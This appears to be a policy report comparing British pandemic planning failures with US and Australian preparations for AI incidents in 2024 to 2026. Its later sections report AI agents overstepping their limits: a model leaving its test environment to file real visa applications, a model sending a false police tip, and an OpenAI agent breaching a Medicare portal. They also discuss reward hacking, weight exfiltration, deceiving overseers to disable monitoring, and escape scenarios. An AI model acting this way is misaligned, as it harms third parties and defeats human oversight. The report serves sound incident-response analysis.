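For infectious diseases, the health department wrote two scenarios:

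| Year | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: people ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 fell between the health department's planning categories of influenza and "other new disease". The department had taken its figures for the second category from SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. It used those figures even though its expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised in 2013 that another such outbreak was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate more than that.

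Officials calculated the influenza deaths as if the government took no countermeasures, but in the other scenario they assumed that basic contact tracing (finding and monitoring the people a patient has met) would end the outbreak. As a result, nobody had to work out what would happen if a new disease required contact tracing for millions of people.

Influenza was at the top of the list for good reason. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a senior official told him that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century. That is about 14 per cent over five years (1 − 0.97^5). She put the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. The briefing therefore combined the frequency of all three pandemics with a severity worse than any of them. In Britain, the pandemic of 1918 killed about 228,000 people, and those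 of 1957 and 1968 killed roughly 5,000 and 37,500.

Experts throughout the Western world also considered influenza the greatest threat, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer since 2019, still does. Before Covid-19, Britain had had only one confirmed case of SARS, which did not spread to anyone else, and five of MERS, a deadlier coronavirus first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012. Jervis thought people learn most from events that had serious consequences for their own country, so he would have expected this limited experience to matter.

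### What the 2011 strategy assumed

The Department of Health published its influenza strategy in November 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. The planners assumed that half the population might fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of those might die. Among the 67 million people living in Britain in 2020, that would mean up to 837,500 deaths. The planners told local services to prepare to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

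The planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus abroad or when it arrived, and that they could not rely on local restrictions to "buy time". Healthy people should therefore carry on as normal while taking precautions such as washing their hands. Ministers would rely on voluntary compliance and keep legal restrictions as a last resort. The planners also expected antiviral medicines and vaccination to reduce the harm. This was reasonable for influenza, because antivirals existed and manufacturers already made a new vaccine every year, but coronaviruses had no equivalent antivirals or yearly vaccine.

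The planners wrote that they could adapt the strategy to an outbreak of another infectious disease, such as SARS. Officials summed this up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Parts of the strategy could serve for any disease, but planners who expect containment to fail have little reason to build the laboratories and tracing teams that containment requires.

Hancock told the Inquiry that this "flawed doctrine" was a much bigger error than choosing the wrong virus. He had been in charge for 18 months when the pandemic began, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited. Whitty "half" agreed, and added that the government also needed a plan for when containment fails.

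The two errors are connected. Influenza typically passes from one person to the next in about three days, which leaves contact tracers little time, so people planning for influenza were naturally pessimistic about containment. But Hancock has a point, because a strategy for influenza alone could still have considered closing schools or keeping people at home if the virus was as deadly as the planners feared. Hancock also says that the preference for voluntary measures was a deliberate policy, not merely a habit, and that the government had reaffirmed it in 2017 under his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt.

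The strategy did not change between 2011 and the pandemic. Officials noted in November 2018 and again a year later that it needed a "refresh", but they had only minor changes in mind.

### Exercise Alice

After SARS, British officials practised for a coronavirus outbreak, running exercises in England and Wales, Northern Ireland and Scotland in 2003 and 2004. Participants in the first, Shipshape, stressed contact tracing, quarantine and health checks at the border. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that countries with large SARS outbreaks had controlled them with such measures, without a vaccine or a rapid test.

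In 2015 a traveller brought MERS to South Korea and started a major outbreak in its hospitals. In response, England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, commissioned a one-day discussion exercise called Alice (Davies, 2016). Thirty-two health officials met in London on February 15, 2016, to discuss an imaginary outbreak of MERS in England. The outbreak began with three patients who had returned from Saudi Arabia and grew to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts.

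Many of the participants' questions became urgent four years later. According to Public Health England's *The report on Exercise Alice* (2016), they wanted to know what had happened to the roughly 17,000 people South Korea had quarantined. They disagreed about whether isolation should be voluntary or compulsory for people exposed to the virus, and they discussed using hotels. They could not decide whether to screen travellers at ports. They also questioned the official definition of a close contact, which covered only people who had met a patient with symptoms.

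The participants listed 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea, a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation, and a way to increase testing capacity. But Hallett found that the health department never assigned them to anyone. Its most senior official, Sir Christopher Wormald, said some were partly completed. Nobody produced the briefing on South Korea or the quarantine plan. According to a written answer in Parliament, ministers first received a copy of the exercise report on December 1, 2020, after a Freedom of Information request.

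Completing the actions would have helped, but it is uncertain how much. The officials at Exercise Alice were planning for an outbreak with hundreds of contacts, and they thought even that was unlikely.

### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus was a much larger exercise. Planning started in 2014, but the response to Ebola in West Africa delayed it, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). From October 18 to 20, 2016, more than 950 people from the health service, 13 government departments, the devolved nations, local emergency groups and six prisons took part. They worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. In the scenario, Britain was in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

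Participants concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They found too little spare capacity in hospitals, social care and the handling of the dead. Because the scenario began in week seven of the pandemic, they could not practise stopping the virus early.

In February 2017 a committee of the National Security Council discussed pandemic influenza, with Prime Minister Theresa May present. It agreed that the government should plan for pandemics with different characteristics, consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, and look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. The next month the government set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to follow up. The board's plan of April 2017 covered triage of patients, social care, staff absence, the handling of the dead and a draft law, but left out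 all three of the committee's requests.

This is the best evidence that the influenza plan had narrowed what officials worked on. Ministers had raised the missing questions, but officials went back to working on how to cope. They were still responding to Cygnus by addressing the weaknesses it had exposed, but its designers had started the scenario too late to expose any others.

According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus*, the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each. But in April 2018 the responsible ministers wrote that there was "more to do" and promised another update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline. The board then did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Hallett also found that nobody in the health department or Public Health England, the national public health agency, had considered Alice and Cygnus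 together and asked how Britain might stop a new disease from becoming a pandemic.

### Early 2020

The shortage of tests was the clearest consequence. Public Health England's chief executive, Duncan Selbie, told the Inquiry that his agency was supposed to develop a test and pass it to laboratories, mostly in the health service. It had never planned mass testing or mass contact tracing, and when its staff spoke of a "large scale" outbreak of a dangerous disease, they meant a few hundred cases. The influenza scenario gave the agency no reason to plan for more, because a small sample of tests is enough to follow the spread of a disease that half the population is going to catch anyway.

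On March 12, 2020, the government stopped testing and tracing people with mild symptoms in the community and kept its scarce tests mainly for hospitals. Officials then had to build a national system from scratch. Scientists advising the health department had noted in January 2017 that limited laboratory capacity would affect diagnosis in a pandemic. Public Health England replied that it had done everything it could and was unlikely to use private laboratories.

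Officials had some experience with border measures from the Ebola epidemic, when they screened travellers at airports that received more than 97 per cent of the relevant passengers. But the screening was part of their plans for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, which they kept separate from pandemic planning. Britain introduced no general quarantine for arrivals until June 8, 2020. Repeating the Ebola screening in January would probably not have been enough, because it relied on symptoms and many people with Covid-19 had none.

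On March 23 Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered the population to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, described the lockdown as "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to use it. By then the government had effectively abandoned the 2011 strategy, which Hancock called "woefully inadequate". As in the Cuban missile crisis, earlier planning affected which options were ready but did not determine the leaders' final decision.

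### What influenza planning supplied, and what else went wrong

Some of the preparation for influenza was useful, and the government would have started from a worse position with no pandemic plan. Hospitals used protective equipment that the government had stockpiled for an influenza pandemic. The law that the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board had been drafting became a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. COBR, the scientific advisory groups and the local emergency groups were already in place.

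The board's work was also short of money and staff. In August 2017 Hammond warned that the health department had not committed enough resources to the programme. During the year the board did not meet, many of the same civil contingency staff were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Ministers also let the subject drop. The committee that discussed Cygnus in February 2017 never met again, and Hancock said he found it reassuring that a board existed.

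These explanations account well for why officials did not finish preparing for influenza, but less well for what they left out. The board wrote its work plan before the no-deal preparations reached their height, and even a department short of money could have produced a briefing paper on South Korea. Lack of information doesn't explain the omissions well either, since the participants in Alice had asked most of the right questions.

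SARS and MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do, so Hallett rejected some government departments' claim to the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Her expert witness Jimmy Whitworth said a coronavirus pandemic had been "a reasonable bet" before 2020. But Hallett agreed with Whitworth and his colleague Charlotte Hammer that it was unreasonable to expect full preparation for an unknown disease on this scale. Giving influenza priority was sensible, but treating it as representative of every other pandemic was a mistake.

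George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for a lockdown. So a whole profession probably shared the influenza precedent, and it shouldn't be blamed only on the habits of one British office.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea also prepared for its last epidemic, with better results. After 2015 it built up spare hospital beds for isolating patients, including rooms with ventilators and dialysis machines. It created a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. Hallett reports that after detecting its first Covid-19 cases in January 2020, the country rapidly identified and isolated people who might be infectious. Taiwan, which had suffered badly from SARS, traced and quarantined contacts within days and restricted international travel early.

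Officials in both places believed they could halt a virus if they had the right infrastructure, but the British planners of 2011 did not. Both views were reasonable given each side's experience. The South Koreans were also lucky that the next threat was another coronavirus. A fast-moving influenza would have given their contact tracers less time, and Britain's antivirals would have been more useful.

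Luck is only part of the explanation, because Covid-19 was not very similar to MERS. MERS had spread mainly in hospitals, and at first there was little sign of widespread infection without symptoms. South Korea's laboratories were useful because they could test for a new virus once someone had developed the test. Britain's influenza vaccines and antivirals could not be adapted to a new virus like this. A country preparing for a repeat of its last epidemic is therefore safer if it buys supplies and equipment that also work against other diseases.

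### Remedies and progress by 2026

Hallett made ten recommendations, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* sets out in full. She said officials should assess several scenarios for each risk and consider how to prevent an emergency as well as deal with its consequences. She wanted the four governments of the United Kingdom to hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years and publish the findings within three months. She also called for "red teams" from outside government to challenge officials' plans and for a new independent body to assess the country's preparedness.

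The Secretariat had begun to change its method before Hallett reported. In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, in the first outside review of the national risk assessment, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. The 2022 edition included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. A 2023 biological security strategy provided for a group of chief scientific advisers to challenge policy, but they work for the government, and Hallett wanted critics from outside it.

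The government held its national exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. The designers chose a new enterovirus, from a family of viruses that can cause meningitis and paralysis, and set its origin on a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). They avoided both influenza and coronaviruses. Unlike Cygnus, the exercise started when the disease emerged and included attempts to contain it. In January 2026, ministers told the House of Lords that a final phase on recovery would follow that summer and a full report in the winter, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*. The report would therefore come more than a year after the first three phases, although Hallett's three-month limit runs from the end of an exercise.

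In March 2026 the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 document. In England, the UK government (2026) aims to have diagnostic tests that it can expand to the whole population, contact tracing that can grow, and evidence on border measures. It has set aside about £1 billion for health protection over the current spending period. The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH policy response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2026* (2026) called the strategy an important step forward but asked for clearer governance and a sustained workforce.

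Hallett wanted the government to stop relying on a single lead department for emergencies that affect the whole country, and ministers have only partly followed her recommendation. Under the new strategy, the Cabinet Office provides leadership in a catastrophe, but the health department remains the lead department for pandemics.

The government has also promised response plans for all five main routes of transmission, including insects and contaminated food or water. Officials wrote the respiratory plan first and tested a draft in Pegasus. They intended to adapt it for the other four routes during 2026, much as their predecessors had intended to adapt the influenza strategy for SARS.

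## US plans for AI incidents, 2024 to 2026

American officials started planning for AI incidents by adapting their plans for cyberattacks, much as British officials meant to adapt their influenza plan for other diseases. In 2024 and 2025 the Americans mostly treated an AI system as something an attacker might use or break into. In October 2026, three federal agencies defined a separate kind of incident, in which an AI agent takes a serious action that nobody told it to take. The idea that agencies overlook autonomous action therefore fits the earlier American documents fairly well but the later ones badly. Even so, the agencies published their definition as cybersecurity guidance and based their recommended practices on existing cybersecurity standards.

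### Three categories, two exercises and a playbook

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published guidelines on AI for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies. The guidelines used risk categories from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that defends civilian computer networks. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, CISA analysed risk assessments that the agencies overseeing 16 sectors had completed that January, and sorted the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI.

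*Inside the DHS's AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure*, IBM's summary of the guidelines, lists "autonomy" among the design failures. This classes autonomous action as a defect, although an agent can exceed its instructions because it is good at its task. An operator who classifies such an event as a design failure might repair the agent and tell nobody, but would call CISA or the FBI about an attack.

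In June 2024 CISA ran the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia working through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. CyberScoop quoted Clayton Romans, a CISA official, as saying there were "multiple potential ways in which AI could be vulnerable". Scale AI hosted a second exercise. CISA's designers limited what participants could discover, because people who rehearse an attack on an AI system will mostly find weaknesses in their defences against attackers. The designers of Exercise Cygnus also limited what participants could learn, by starting the scenario too late for anyone to practise containment.

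About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises and helped shape the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025. It guides AI developers, suppliers and users in voluntarily sharing cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners, according to CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025). The playbook defines an AI incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or creates, or of information stored on either.

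Under that definition, the medicine wholesaler's agent in the invented case would not have caused an AI incident, because it interfered with a health authority's ordering portal that no AI system had enabled or created. The health authority could still have reported the misused password as an ordinary cyber incident, but nobody following the definition would have asked about the agent.

CISA's job is cyber defence, so its playbook for sharing cyber information doesn't show that the whole government had missed something. Few AI agents in 2024 could have caused an incident like the wholesaler's, so lack of experience explains these early documents at least as well as habit does.

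### Where an autonomous act would register

The federal government has had a general plan for computer emergencies since 2016. In December 2024 CISA published a draft revision, the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), for public comment. The draft keeps the definition of a cyber incident from a 2016 presidential directive, which covers any event on or through a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, networks, the information on them or the infrastructure they control. This definition doesn't require an attacker, so it would be a cyber incident if an AI agent corrupted a hospital's records unprompted, just as if a hacker had done it.

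Officials rate each incident on a scale from 0 to 5. The plan applies to incidents at Level 2 or above. Those at Level 3 or above count as "significant", and federal agencies may then form a joint group to coordinate the response. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Meaning | An autonomous act that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential | An agent tries a password on an outside website and fails |
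| 1, low | Unlikely to affect public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | An agent files a few false forms on a government website |
| 2, medium | May affect one of these | The wholesaler's agent leaves two hospitals short of insulin for a day |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable effect | Agents at several wholesalers disrupt medicine orders across a state |
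| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant effect | An agent disables the control system of a regional power grid |
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical services, national government or American lives | Agents that their operators cannot stop disable several grids at once |

An autonomous act would reach Level 2 only if it took place on or through a network, endangered a system or its data, and threatened some public interest. Some alarming acts would score lower. For example, an agent might copy its own model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to a rented server, where the copy sits unused. This could be an early step towards loss of control, but it has harmed nobody, so an official could reasonably rate it at Level 1. A specialist who expected the copy to start running and spread could argue for Level 3, because that level covers likely effects as well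 as actual ones. The scale includes no guidance on making that judgement. It was designed with human intruders in mind, and its 2016 chart has a column for the "intended consequence" of an action, such as stealing information or committing a financial crime.

The plan also divides the response into four lines of work. CISA helps victims protect their systems, the FBI and the Justice Department pursue the culprits, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence, and the victim manages its own recovery. None of these is meant for the operator of an agent that has caused damage elsewhere, although the operator may be the only party able to switch the agent off. CISA stresses that the plan is a flexible framework, not a step-by-step manual, so a coordinator could still bring the operator in. The plan covers only the cyber side of an incident, so other officials,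 working under other procedures, would deal with the missing insulin.

### The order to adapt cyber plans

In July 2025 the White House made the reuse of existing plans official policy. Its AI Action Plan called for "incorporation of AI Incident Response actions into existing incident response doctrine" (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan also called for changes to CISA's playbooks for cyber incidents, including a requirement that agencies' information security chiefs consult their chief AI officers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that response teams' standards, practices and equipment would cover AI.

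Raunak and Cihon, who both work at NIST, presented their slides at a workshop there on May 14, 2026. They proposed two categories. In the first, the AI system is the object of an attack, as when someone steals a model or plants instructions for it to follow. In the second, the system is the subject, and its use or failure causes harm. They divided this category into misuse and malfunction. Their examples of malfunction included false answers and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to encourage.

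An agent that exceeds its authority while working well doesn't fit easily under either misuse or malfunction. But NIST staff asked on one slide whether the existing cyber guidance was sufficient and whether AI incidents were "any different". In its invitation to the workshop, which had more than 400 participants, NIST had already described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are "both targets and sources of risk". That November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the report on the event and listed "unintended actions" alongside misuse and malfunction.

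### An incident that nobody instructed

Between the workshop and that report, federal documents began to use "super intelligence", or SI, where they had used "AI". The term does not mean that the system is more intelligent than people. It appears throughout *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence service, published in mid-October. The practices are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026) adds in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that they apply especially to models that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards.

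The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as a significant, "uninstructed" action by an agent that breaks the explicit or implicit limits its operator set on the task, or weakens the measures that keep people in charge of the agent. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organization. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker has planted instructions on a web page, or someone has deliberately built a hidden trigger into the model, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed.

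This is slightly narrower than what "autonomous action" means in this report, because an agent could do great damage without compromising any limits if its operator had set none, even implicitly.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) applies the definition to a real case. The AI company Anthropic was testing a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The model had left the practice environment its operator had set for it, although nobody had hacked it and it had not broken into anything.

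In a footnote, the agencies compare a control incident, whose source is an AI system, with NIST's existing category of a cybersecurity incident, whose target is a system or information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another organization's computers without being told to. An OpenAI agent did this to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. A control incident can also fall outside computer security. The agencies' examples include agents moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without permission.

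The source and target differ less than they seem to, because NIST's older definition also covers violations of an organization's security or acceptable use policies, whoever commits them. A determined official could have counted the visa applications as a breach of acceptable use and investigated no further. The new category is useful because it leads staff to ask who or what instructed the action, which the old definition did not require.

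That question is hard to answer quickly. Staff can often see within minutes that someone or something has used a stolen password, but they may need days to find out whether the agent read a planted instruction, followed an employee's careless order, or acted unprompted. In the first hours, responders therefore have to act on the effects, as in an ordinary cyber incident, and classify the incident later. The guidance allows for this by asking companies to collect and analyse evidence while they contain the agent.

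### New content in a cybersecurity document

The agencies issued the practices as "Joint Cybersecurity Information" and grouped them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of these come from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used list of what an organization should do to manage cyber risk. The agencies cite the matching Framework entry beside individual measures.

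Those citations show roughly how well the old procedures fit. The first practice, on technical controls, contains ten measures, nine of which cite the Framework or NIST's guide to handling cyber incidents. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions. It probably has no cybersecurity reference because defenders do not give instructions to intruders. Limiting an agent's access to what it needs, however, is almost the same task as limiting an employee's.

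A company's security staff already know the Framework, so they can add an agent to the procedures they use every week. But staff in charge of payments or machinery may not read cybersecurity guidance, even though the agencies' own examples include unauthorized payments and machine movements.

The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. This lets them learn about precursors that would score low on the cyber severity scale. They have not yet produced their own scale, and list common severity scores as future work. For now, they advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, so two companies could rate the same behaviour quite differently.

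Reporting is the fifth stage, and companies can report incidents and near-misses to all three agencies. In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force issued guidance telling developers to disclose incidents immediately. The day before, at its first formal meeting, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, in charge of designing a second channel through which companies would report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The guidance is advice to companies, not a plan for the federal response. The 2024 draft cyber plan assigns a lead agency to each federal line of work, but the guidance does not assign lead agencies for a control incident.

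Another of Anthropic's cases shows why reporting deadlines may matter less than monitoring. In July a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

### Why cyber agencies kept the work

Lack of information is a good explanation for why American officials handled autonomous action mainly through cybersecurity in their 2024 documents. It doesn't explain the document of October 2026, when the agencies had defined the danger precisely and still used the cyber format. Routine is a better explanation for that document, which took its stages and references from standards NIST had already written, much as Air Force planners turned to existing plans when Kennedy asked for a strike on Cuba.

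The White House's decision is at least as good an explanation. In the Action Plan, the White House had told agencies to build on existing doctrine, so they would have done so even if they had preferred to start afresh. The agencies' interests could also explain it, since cyber agencies gain staff and influence if AI incidents count as cyber incidents. Agencies would have produced the same document under any of these explanations, so the document can't be used to tell which is correct.

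The guidance's definition excludes intruders and covers actions outside computing. Officials who were simply following a cyber routine would probably have described a misbehaving agent as a kind of intruder. They wrote the definition when the known incidents were small and no disaster had forced them to act, although Allison expected large changes only after undeniable failure. Anthropic's public disclosure on October 9 probably did not prompt the guidance, because three agencies are unlikely to have drafted and approved it in about a week. In the American case, routine seems to have influenced which institutions did the work and how they presented it more than whether they noticed the problem.

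### The auditors' view

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity*. The report at first seems to support the original hypothesis, because it describes AI mainly as a tool for attackers and defenders. One of its cases, from June 2026, is a criminal testing laboratory in which AI agents looked for new attack techniques in security research and tried malicious code against security products. In another, from February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check.

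The agents in these cases did what someone had told them to do, so their actions were "instructed" in the terms of the October guidance. GAO describes attackers using agents to "autonomously carry out multiple stages of an attack", but here "autonomously" means that the attacker gave little further input after choosing the goal.

The GAO report left out agents that order medicines or fill in visa forms because they were outside its subject. GAO had set out to examine how AI helps attackers and defenders, what difficulties defenders face and what policies might help. Several of its 16 policy options would still limit autonomous action by the defenders' own tools. One would require human authorization before an AI system takes a consequential security action, and another would restrict autonomous AI in consequential functions until someone has certified it. Because of the report's scope, an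 official who read nothing else would conclude that AI matters mostly to hackers and the people trying to stop them.

### Powers written for other purposes

Other agencies had no AI procedure to adapt, so they used legal powers they already had. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A presidential order in June had called for a voluntary framework in which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, Lawfare (2026) argues that the episode left the government with a licensing system in practice.

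Congress wrote export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. The controls gave the Commerce Department the power to make a company withdraw a model, which the October guidance cannot give NIST. But an official acting under export law has to justify the decision in terms of exports, and the danger from an agent acting on its own doesn't depend on which country its users live in.

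The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It was investigating possible consumer protection violations and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC was using its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. It may well obtain the facts about an autonomous act this way, but the legal question is whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them. A company that had described its agent's faults honestly might therefore face little liability.

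These investigations may also discourage reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and when engineers knew would help a prosecutor or plaintiff as much as it would help another safety team. NIST wants companies to volunteer such reports while the FTC is demanding documents about safety incidents. Unless the government limits how other agencies can use the reports, a cautious company lawyer would advise writing as little as possible.

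### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, explicitly refers to "loss of control". Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control of a model resulting in death or bodily injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

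The reports go to an office that deals with earthquakes and wildfires rather than to a cyber agency, which shows that the subject could be handled outside cybersecurity. Unlike the federal guidance, the law is compulsory, but its threshold is much higher. The table shows how the main definitions would probably apply to four events, of which only the visa case is real.

| Event | Cyber incident (2016 directive) | AI incident (CISA playbook, 2025) | Control incident (October 2026) | Critical safety incident (SB 53) |
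|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's planted instruction makes an agent leak its user's files | Yes | Yes | No, because the attacker instructed it | No |
| A model files real visa applications during a test | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
| The wholesaler's agent uses an employee's password to change medicine orders | Yes | No | Yes | Only if it amounts to loss of control and someone is hurt |
| An agent deceives its developer to switch off monitoring in ordinary use | Probably | Probably | Yes | Only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe |

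The broadest definition of autonomous action is therefore in a voluntary document. SB 53, which is mandatory, covers only the most serious cases, so a developer could comply with it without reporting an event like the visa applications.

### What officials believe

Individual officials may worry about dangers that their agencies' procedures leave out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported on a survey released on September 2, 2026, in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans will lose control of AI at 10 per cent or more. Nearly half of the respondents were serving or had served in the Defense Department, which was then in a fierce dispute over the military use of AI.

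The result counts only worried people, so it cannot show what share of all officials agree with them. Former officials no longer run any procedures, and people involved in a dispute about military AI may think about its dangers more than their colleagues elsewhere do. Respondents may also have understood "losing control" differently when they estimated its likelihood, from a single runaway weapon to the strict sense of the term.

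Still, the survey makes it harder to argue that no one in the security agencies had thought of the idea. It came out six weeks before the October guidance, so some officials were taking the risk seriously before their government had defined a control incident. But even an official who puts the risk at 10 per cent has to record events on the agency's form.

### Whether cyber procedures are enough

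Good security would have prevented or contained many of the known incidents. If Anthropic had blocked its test model from every website except the practice form, the model could not have reached the State Department. If nobody had left the password in a shared folder, the wholesaler's agent could not have used it. An agent, like a human intruder, has to work through accounts, networks and permissions, and a defender can restrict all of these without knowing why the agent acted.

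Experience is also a good reason to start with the cyber team in an emergency. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, observes that many organizations have tested their cyber response plans in exercises and in real cases of data theft and ransomware, and recommends updating those plans for AI. Levitt and March's "competency trap" suggests that a practised team might do better with an imperfect procedure than a new AI unit would with an ideal one it had never used.

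Critics of this view mostly have a different kind of event in mind. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose new model speeds up AI research about tenfold. Tests show that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's secure network. The company keeps using it because a less careful competitor might otherwise get ahead. The model suggests ways to make its own container more secure, but the scientists do not always understand why these should work. Some employees are alarmed but don't know which official to call.

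In the scenario, a firewall would not raise an alarm until very late, because the company has given the model its access, the staff want it to keep working, and nobody has broken in. Officials know that losing control of AI is possible but rank it below misuse and competition with China. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend that the government learn what is happening inside companies before there is a breach, through regular interviews with employees, a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and inspectors based at the companies, as in nuclear safety. They also recommend an AI emergency unit, drills, clearer responsibilities for each agency, and plans with set triggers. When they wrote, the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks.

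The scenario assumes, among other things, that AI systems will sharply accelerate AI research and that developers may be unable to control an agent's goals. Wasil and colleagues argue that these assumptions are plausible but do not estimate how likely they are. The scenario is therefore a reason to have a plan, but it doesn't show how much money and attention the plan deserves compared with everyday cyber defence.

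In a 2025 study for the research institute RAND, Somani and colleagues raise problems that do not depend on such a rapid acceleration. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently during testing. Once a company releases a model for anyone to download, people can run and modify it with hardly any oversight. Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, protection for whistleblowers, and tracking of the computing power that such a system would need. They also want governments to consider requiring developers to report incidents.

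By late 2026 American officials had acted on part of this advice. They had a definition of a control incident, though not of loss of control in the strict sense. They had opened reporting channels and advised companies to run drills and work with outside auditors. They still lacked a common severity score, so there was no agreed point at which a company's problem becomes a national emergency. RAND had identified this gap in escalation the year before.

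Cyber procedures are probably sufficient for most incidents that companies have disclosed, if someone also asks why the agent acted and whether other copies are likely to do the same. These procedures depend on an operator who is willing and able to cut off the agent's access. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the operator is unwilling at first and may later be unable. Officials would then need the authority to order a company to stop using its own model. The nearest American precedent is the Commerce Department's use of export law in June 2026.

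## An AI agent's breach of an Australian government portal, 2026

Australian officials had to deal with a breach by another organisation's AI agent before they had a procedure for one. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked an experimental agent to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The agent couldn't find the figures, so it got past the access controls of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, read public and non-public files, and left files of its own on the server. Nobody had told it to do this. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the federal agency Services Australia. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) described the breach as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

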